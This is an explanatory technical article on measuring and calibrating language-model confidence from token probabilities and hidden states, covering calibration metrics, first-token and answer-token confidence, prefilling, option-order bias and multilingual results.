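# Calibrating language models from their internal probabilities: token confidence, trained correctness heads, and what is lost when the probabilities are hidden

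## What calibration is and which internal signals can be read

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Researchers use these probabilities, and the activations inside the network that produce them, to build a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. If 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.7 and about 700 of them are correct, the score is calibrated at that level.

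Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading probability forecasts in 1950, long before language models, and much of today's calibration vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Calibration is harder for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list.

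### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the network gives each candidate token a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the form that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) uses, a temperature T first divides every logit:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

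Here z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne and D Perth, and gives the four letters the logits 2, 4, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 65.71. Canberra's letter gets a probability of 54.60/65.71, or 0.83, Sydney's gets 0.11, Melbourne's 0.04 and Perth's 0.02. This sum leaves out the many thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary. Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability or logprob, which is about −0.19 for 0.83.

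Temperature changes how sharply the probability concentrates on the most likely option. With the same invented logits, option B has a probability of 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.58 at T = 2, while the order of the options stays the same. At most one of these figures can match how often the model is right on questions like this. Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities by setting the temperature to get that match.

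### Probable text and true claims

The 0.83 is the probability that the letter B comes next. The softmax doesn't guarantee that this equals the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and every method of reading confidence from a model's internals has to account for any difference between the two.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why a model's token probabilities may not match the probability of an event. A model trained to imitate written text will produce "heads" as often as people write it in such sentences, which may have little to do with this coin. A model trained to guess correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because always guessing the likelier side gives the most right guesses. Each model can do what it was trained to do without giving "heads" a probability of 0.6. Wagner and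 Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate probability estimator, the sound way to get the probability of an event is to have the model state it in its output.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) points out that the log-probabilities of a model like GPT-3 express uncertainty over how to word a claim, not over the claim itself. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty that a single next-token distribution mixes together. After "The capital of Australia is", the probability may be split between naming the city and first remarking that it is a planned one, between writing "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", or between Canberra and Sydney. Only the last split bears on whether the answer is true, but all three lower the probability of the token "Canberra".

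Token probabilities can also be too high. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) note in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that the tokens of a final answer can be very likely given the preceding reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. For example, a model that has just multiplied two numbers incorrectly will copy the wrong product into its conclusion with a probability close to 1.

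Token probabilities may still track correctness well, but finding out requires comparing them with graded answers.

### Perfect calibration and how to look for it

The measurement needs two inputs per answer: a confidence score, and a correctness label that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p from 0 to 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

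Calibration is a property of a population of answers. Knowing that Canberra is the right answer isn't enough to tell whether 0.83 was the right confidence. Guo and colleagues observe that a finite test can't establish the equation exactly either, because the scores are continuous. A test set might contain only one answer with confidence 0.8312, and the accuracy on one answer can only be 0% or 100%.

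Correctness labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they depend on the grading rule. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded the answers of five open models under two rules. The lenient rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference text or the reference contains it, while the strict rule requires an exact match. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, ACT" passes the lenient rule and fails the strict one. Switching to the strict rule lowered measured accuracy by an average of 0.106 across 15 combinations of model and dataset, even though the models' answers and confidence scores were unchanged.

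Because confidence scores are continuous, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, usually with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and overconfidence falls below it. Some descriptions swap the axes, which puts overconfidence above the diagonal, so it helps to check the labels before reading the curve. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds.

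Here is an invented test of 100 questions, simplified to only three confidence values. The Canberra answer is one of the 30 in the middle row.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.83 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

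$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

In the example, the weighted average gap is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.054. **Maximum calibration error (MCE)** is the largest single gap, here 0.10. It suits settings where the worst case matters most, but a bin with only one answer can set its value by chance.

Both depend on the choice of bins, which the original definition of ECE left open, according to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). Equal-width bins divide the scale into even intervals, such as 0.8 to 0.9, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. The two can give very different results when scores cluster near 1, because most of the equal-width bins are then almost empty.

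Binning also adds error. Twenty answers that each have an 80% chance of being right will often produce 15 or 17 right ones instead of 16, and the average distance from 0.80 is about 0.07. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite test. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated such a model a million times, with 200 answers per run and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was systematically too high. Wide bins can also make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin offset each other. In the paper's tests, equal-count bins came closer to the true error.

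How much this matters depends on the size of the difference being compared. Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three classifiers. Kim and Kang compared token probabilities with stated confidence in language models. They found that switching between ECE estimators changed the difference between the two by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt under which they read the token probabilities changed it by 0.287. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence, whereas a difference of 0.3 will hold under any reasonable choice of bins.

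### Ranking, and a score that fits both

Calibration concerns the value of the score, while discrimination concerns whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between absolute confidence scores, which should match how often answers are right, and relative ones, which only have to rank answers correctly.

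**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table above has 80 right and 20 wrong answers, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 1,125 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but make the ECE much worse.

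The **Brier score** responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the label, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the invented test is 0.146, which is made up of three parts. The uncertainty of the test set, which depends only on the overall accuracy, contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. The squared calibration gaps add 0.0035. Resolution, meaning how far the accuracy of the groups spreads around the overall 80%, subtracts 0.0175. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no other report scores better on average than the true probability. But the total alone doesn't show which part changed, and a model can get a better Brier score than another just by answering more questions correctly.

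Many applications use confidence to decide when not to answer. In selective answering, the system withholds every answer that scores below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.9, the invented model answers 50% of the questions with a risk of 10%. At 0.8, it answers 80% with a risk of 13.75%, and with no threshold it answers everything with a risk of 20%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (**AURC**) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and is about 0.12 here if tied answers are ordered randomly.

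Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average weighs an error at the top of the ranking far more than one lower down. A single wrong answer at the top makes the risk 100% when the system answers one question, 50% when it answers two and 33% when it answers three. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers given by the total number of questions instead of the number answered. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) is the average risk of an undetected error. This change reordered the competing methods on five of six datasets, but AURC remains in common use.

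### Why ECE needs a partner

If every answer in the invented test gets the same score of 0.8 instead of one of the three confidence values, all 100 answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80.

| Metric | Three-level score | Constant 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0 |
| MCE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.146 | 0.160 |
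| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The constant wins on both calibration errors, and it is useless for picking out a wrong answer. Any threshold accepts everything or nothing.

Real scores come close to this. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on graded answers to recalibrate the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked about its own answer. On the science questions of the SciQ dataset, ECE for Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.38 to 0.03, but AUROC stayed at 0.48. Ministral-3-8B ended at an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.51. Both models' scores are well calibrated by ECE, yet they separate correct answers from incorrect ones only about as well as chance.

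Srey and colleagues also prove a limit. If I is the mutual information between the score and correctness (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and a is the model's accuracy, then

$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2a(1-a)}}$$

If a model is 80% accurate and a score contains 0.01 nats of information about whether its answers are correct (nats are units of information based on natural logarithms), the score's AUROC cannot exceed 0.68. Remapping a score does not add information, so when a score contains almost no information about correctness, improving on it requires a different signal.

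ECE can also miss a large improvement. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and read its token probability in two places: after the bare question, and after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. Average ECE was almost the same in both places (0.309 and 0.308), but the ranking got much better, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. ECE barely changed because the scores went from mostly too low to consistently too high, at about the same average distance from accuracy. Kim and Kang recommend always reporting a ranking metric alongside ECE.

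Even together, the two measures miss some problems. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that ECE is deceptively low when scores cluster in a narrow band near the model's average accuracy, so they print reliability diagrams next to every figure. *BAS* (2026), which introduces a metric based on the consequences of acting on a wrong answer, shows that models with similar ECE, and even similar AURC, can differ in how many extremely confident errors they make. Someone who acts automatically on any answer scored above 0.99 should therefore count the errors above that threshold directly.

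Most model developers don't publish these numbers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. They want every benchmark to include a calibration score alongside its main score. This would take little extra work for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tasks, since the labels already exist. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because it is unclear what counts as the prediction or as a correct one.

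Their case for the change is strong, but they rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, and their own motivating example contradicts that. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose errors come flagged. A constant confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated for either model but would flag no errors. Flagging errors requires discrimination, which AUROC measures. If a leaderboard showed only ECE, the constant would get a perfect score.

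### The signals inside the model

White-box methods compute confidence from token probabilities or hidden states, the vectors of activations inside the network. Black-box methods use only the model's output text, for instance by asking the model to state its confidence or by checking whether repeated answers agree. Black-box methods work with any model, while *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that white-box access is often unavailable for commercial ones.

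White-box signals differ in what information they use and how much computation they need. Ma and colleagues sort them by the number of model runs. Single-pass signals reuse the probabilities from the original answer, while multi-pass signals require running the model again.

| Signal | What it reads | Model runs | Labels to build it? | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | Probability of the reply's first token, usually an option letter | One | No | Logprobs at the first position |
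| Answer-token confidence | Combined probability of the tokens that state the answer | One | No | Logprobs of those tokens, and a way to locate them |
| Sequence average | Arithmetic or geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response | One | No | Logprobs of every generated token |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct | Two: the answer, then the check | No | Logprobs of "True" and "False" in the second run |
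| P(IK) | Hidden states after the question, before any answer | One pass over the question | Yes | Hidden states |
| Correctness head | Hidden states at a chosen layer and token, usually in the answer | One, plus a small classifier | Yes | Hidden states |
| Dropout variation | Changes in answer-token probabilities when parts of the network are switched off at random | One, plus several repeats | No | The model's weights and code |

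P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, researchers sample many answers to each question, grade them, and fit a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the model will get it right. A correctness head works the same way but can also use the answer. Geng and colleagues note a drawback of such classifiers, which is that they need graded examples. The probability-based signals are easy to compute, but a low probability may reflect some property of the language rather than doubt about the fact.

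A "No" in the labels column means only that the score can be computed without graded answers. Checking whether any score in the table is calibrated still requires graded answers.

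## First-token confidence in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest place to check calibration, because they come with an answer key and the model can answer with a single letter. The prompt gives the question and its lettered options, and ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once and reads the probability of each option letter as the next token. Dividing each of these by their sum makes them add up to 1, a step called renormalization. The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and its share is the first-token confidence:

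$$c = \max_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here p_k is the probability of option letter k, and the sum runs over the option letters only.

Renormalizing discards the letters' total probability. In the Canberra example, option B has a probability of 0.83 if the four letters hold all the probability. If the model instead has a 90% chance of opening with "Sure", the letters share the remaining 10% and B has a probability of 0.083 (invented numbers). Renormalizing gives B a score of 0.83 in both cases, so the score doesn't show how likely the model was to start with a letter.

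*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term option mass for the total probability of the permitted answers, which renormalizing discards, and gives an example in which it was tiny. The prompt contained a short note and a four-option reading question with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Alibaba's Qwen3 models began by answering the reading question instead. On Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Renormalizing still produced a forecast for every passage, but the forecasts were no better than chance at ranking which questions a reader would get right (mean AUROC 0.49 across three Qwen3 models, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.55).

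A low option mass doesn't always ruin the score. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. An option letter was the most likely first token on only 9.5% of the questions, yet picking the most likely of the option letters gave the right answer 63.1% of the time. Option mass is therefore a warning sign that is easy to record, but graded answers are needed to tell whether the score still works.

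Even the space before the answer letter affects accuracy and calibration. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front, and evaluators have used both. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two on MMLU with 15 models. Reading the token that includes the space raised accuracy for every model and lowered ECE for 12 of them. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.017. The change also put a different model at the top of the ranking.

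### Early evidence from base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that option-letter probabilities can be well calibrated. The team, at Anthropic, tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The tests included MMLU and every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test collection. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five worked examples, but these came from the same test as the question, which is more help than a model usually gets in practice.

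Larger models were also more accurate, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-Bench tasks. Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that they often answered incorrectly. A model can be calibrated on a subject it often gets wrong, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

These results depended on the model seeing the options before it chose. Without a list, the probability of the right answer would be split among versions with different wording or levels of detail. Listing the options fixes both, and labeling them with letters reduces each option to one token.

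The list of options also makes the task easier, which limits what the calibration result means. To pick Australia's capital from Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, a model only has to find one city more plausible than the others. To test whether the model could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". If that removes Canberra, the model has to reject all three remaining cities. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this. Kadavath and colleagues had more success asking whether a single proposed answer was true, which is the basis of P(True).

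First-token confidence is thus conditional on the right answer being in the list. If the right answer is missing, the renormalized probabilities still add up to 1, and a wrong option gets the highest probability.

### When a chat model doesn't start with a letter

Base models simply continue the text after "Answer:", but chat models have learned to reply to people, so their first token may be "Sure" or the start of a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this makes the likeliest letter differ from the answer that the model goes on to write. They told six chat models to give only a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in each written reply. On MMLU they found:

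| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For confidence scores, the mismatch column matters more than the loss of accuracy. Mixtral's accuracy differs by only 0.4 points between the two methods, but on 9% of the questions the first-token confidence belongs to an option the model didn't give as its answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this happens on about half of the questions.

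Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", but the first-token method still recorded a choice for each. The prompt could also distort the letter probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-Chat opinion-survey questions with the sample reply "Answer: C", C was the most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they instead told the model to start with a letter.

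Sometimes the answer letter comes shortly after the first token. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models open with a space token and that Gemma-7B usually repeats "Answer:" first. Reading the probabilities at the later position made the answers slightly more stable when the question changed in small ways, but the answers the models wrote out were still more stable.

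Newer models still show the problem, depending on the prompt. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, an option letter was the likeliest first token on 86% of MMLU questions for Qwen-2-7B, but on only 11% for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families to respond with only the letter, and they mostly did. In the test where option letters were most often missing from the 20 likeliest tokens, only 3 of 3,600 replies had less than half of their first-token probability on the letters that were among those 20.

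Reasoning models add a new version of the problem because they write out their thinking before they answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues checked 64 questions with thinking switched on, and on every one the most likely first token for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B was the marker that opens the reasoning. Grimbly switched thinking off for the Qwen3 models. The answer letter then comes first again, but the score applies to a model that answers without reasoning, which may not be how anyone uses it.

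A high first-token probability can also reflect only a habit of phrasing. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forcing the reply to start with a less likely token barely changed how often the solution was correct, so the first token in replies like these has almost no information about the answer. All of these newer results come from open-weight models, so they don't show how often the largest commercial models have the same mismatch.

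### Prefilling the start of the reply

One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the reply for the model. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " at the start of the model's turn and read the letter probabilities after it. People had previously used prefilling to get around safety training.

For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, prefilling raised the share of questions where the most likely next token was a letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and a variant of ECE with adaptive bins fell from 0.206 to 0.129. Averaged over 14 tests, prefilling raised the accuracy of eight models by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Using the prompt to ask for only the option was less reliable. For Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, it worked almost as well as prefilling, raising accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, compared with 72.1% for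 prefilling. But it lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%.

Prefilling didn't always work. For Phi-4 on MMLU, it raised the share of letters from 11% to only 41%. A calibration error of 0.129 is also still large. Reading the wrong position caused some of the original miscalibration, but much of it remained at the right position.

The forecasting test shows the same limit more clearly, because prefilling got the models to answer the intended question but did not make their forecasts good. Guo, Zhang and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about ", which raised the median option mass above one half on all nine models they tried. Average AUROC for the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The average Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254, which is still slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored.

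After prefilling, the evaluator should check the option mass again and confirm that each option starts with a different token, since first-token probabilities can't otherwise distinguish the options. It also helps to let the model continue freely for a few words to see what question it is answering.

### The order of the options

Models often favor a letter regardless of the option it labels. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study of 43 models that found a bias toward "A", and another in which reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%. The probability a model assigns to "B" may therefore partly reflect a preference for the letter itself.

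Prior correction divides each option's probability by the average probability the model gives that option's letter, regardless of content, and then renormalizes. As an invented example, suppose a model gives A Sydney 0.45, B Canberra 0.40, C Melbourne 0.10 and D Perth 0.05, and separate tests show that it gives the four letters 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 on average. The correction gives Canberra 0.52 and Sydney 0.29, so the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra. Estimating the averages requires only a small sample of questions with their options reordered, and no answer key.

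Another approach, aggregation, asks the question again with the list reversed and combines the results for each city. Suppose Canberra now gets 0.50, Perth 0.25, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.10. Multiplying each city's two probabilities gives 0.20 for Canberra and 0.07 for Sydney, so Canberra wins. The product is fine for picking an answer but risky as a confidence score, because renormalizing gives Canberra 0.69, which is higher than either reading. Taking the square root of each product before renormalizing gives 0.49.

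*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compares both remedies across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. It separates the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the order changes, from the positional skew, which measures how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. If every option appears equally often in every position, their product is exactly the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter, a common measure of bias. In an invented example, a model with a flip rate of 0.40 and a skew of 0.05 gets the same bias score, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 0.10 and a skew of 0.20, although the first model's answers are much less stable.

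Both remedies roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct option. Prior correction reduced the skew, but almost all the answers that had changed when the options were reordered still did. Combining each order with its reversal stopped the changes on about a third of those questions, partly because the combined answer was the same wrong option each time. A consistent answer across orders can therefore still be wrong.

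Flips are of some use as a sign of uncertainty. Within a benchmark, they were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, and more accurate models had far fewer of them. According to *GYROval*, reordering is the only workable remedy for models that return text without probabilities, because prior correction needs the probabilities.

### First-token uncertainty as a trigger for retrieval

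Instead of reading one letter's probability, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, use the entropy of the first token, which is low when the probability is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread over many. They renormalize over the 50 likeliest tokens, calculate the entropy H, and adjust it for how common the predicted label y is in the dataset:

$$\mathrm{LSFU} = \log_{10}\!\left(H\,(1-P_{\text{prior}}(y))^2+\varepsilon\right)$$

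LSFU stands for log-scale focal uncertainty, P_prior(y) is the share of examples with label y, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The system answers directly when the score is low, and otherwise retrieves similar labeled examples and asks the model again. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of the errors in a labeled sample score above it.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six text-classification datasets, this used about half as many retrievals as retrieving examples every time and averaged 78.1% accuracy, against 72.3%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from one dataset, CB, where constant retrieval cut accuracy to 48.2%. On the other five, the average difference is about 0.1 points. The reduction in retrievals without an overall loss of accuracy is more convincing than the accuracy gain.

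LSFU is weaker as a measure of confidence. On CASIE, a dataset of events in text, accuracy was 88.6% on the tenth of examples with the lowest uncertainty, so about one in nine of those answers was wrong. LSFU isn't a probability, so it has no calibration error unless it is mapped to a probability. The adjustment also lowers the uncertainty of common labels, which makes wrong predictions of those labels harder to catch.

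### Calibration in 16 African languages

Most of these tests are in English. Grimbly measured first-token confidence on AfriMMLU, which has 500 MMLU questions with professional translations into 16 African languages. The models saw each question in four option orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. The seven models in the main comparison had these results, with the African figures averaged over languages:

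| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African | ECE, English | ECE, African | AUROC, English | AUROC, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
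| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

On average, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, and AUROC was 0.216 lower (95% interval 0.198 to 0.233). Asking the models to state their confidence in words gave worse calibration in the African languages than using token probabilities. On questions where both methods gave a usable answer, ECE in these languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, a difference of 0.132 (0.126 to 0.137). In English the difference was 0.000 (−0.005 to 0.007).

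It is hard to tell whether the models are worse at judging their answers in these languages or the questions are just harder for them. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level in the African languages, the AUROC gap almost disappeared and ECE was 0.09 higher in English. Comparing questions matched on their English difficulty left an AUROC gap of 0.191 (0.172 to 0.209). But the models still got more of the African-language versions wrong at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations either.

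Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its own English error rate, if it answered only the ones it was most confident about. The average was 7.6% (5.1% to 10.4%), while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Fitting a correction curve to graded answers in each language cut the ECE on African-language questions from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share the models could answer stayed the same because the correction didn't change the ranking of the answers.

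## Answer-token confidence in free-form replies

Most questions come without lettered options, and a chat model usually answers them in a sentence. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city in the southeast." Only the word "Canberra" answers the question. Answer-token confidence combines the probabilities of only the tokens in that word, so the first step is to find them.

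### Finding the answer

The easiest way to locate the answer in a free-form reply is to fix the format in advance. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to get models to abstain when they are unsure, prompts the model to write its answer after "Answer:" and its stated confidence on the next line. Ma and colleagues use a text pattern to search math solutions for a fixed delimiter, and warn that replies that break the format can cause extraction errors.

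Kim and Kang had some of these problems. Their prompt asked for an answer after "Guess:" and a probability on the next line, with a limit of 32 tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ministral-3-8B often hit the limit before it wrote the probability, and they had to drop about 10% of its replies. Of the same model's 3,837 scored answers, 342 include formatting asterisks, whose probabilities count toward the score.

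Measuring answer-token confidence in a free-form reply requires first finding the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. They find these tokens with simple rules when the possible answers form a short list. For open questions, they first search the reply for the reference answer, and if it isn't there, they ask a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to copy out the short answer. In a check on 1,000 trivia questions, four models extracted the answers from their own replies with success rates of 95% to 99%. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses GPT-4o for the extraction and reports 96.62% accuracy on answer tokens.

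Both methods accept only text that appears word for word in the reply, allow up to five attempts, and discard replies where extraction fails. This keeps the experiments clean, but a deployed system has no reference answer to search for and still needs to score replies that are hard to parse.

### Combining the token probabilities

A tokenizer might split "Canberra" into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.99 (invented numbers). Their product, 0.49, is the probability of the whole word at that point in the reply. Products shrink as answers get longer, so *I-CALM* and many other studies use the geometric mean:

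$$c = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\right)$$

Here p_j is the probability of the j-th answer token, given everything before it, and n is the number of answer tokens. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.79, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.50. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because the rest of the word is almost certain once the model has started it. Averaging understates this uncertainty, and does so more when the tokenizer splits the word into more tokens.

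### Taking the wrong tokens

An extraction error returns a wrong number between 0 and 1 without an error message. If the reply is "Many people say Sydney, but the capital is Canberra", a pattern that takes the first city name will return the confidence for Sydney.

Scoring too much text can also hurt. Orgad and colleagues scored each reply by its least confident token, first in the whole reply and then in the answer alone. The AUROC values below are for trivia questions (TriviaQA), math problems, and questions about which of two professions a pronoun refers to (WinoBias).

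| Model | Dataset | Whole reply | Answer tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Locating the answer helped on trivia and math, but not on WinoBias, where both scores were close to guessing.

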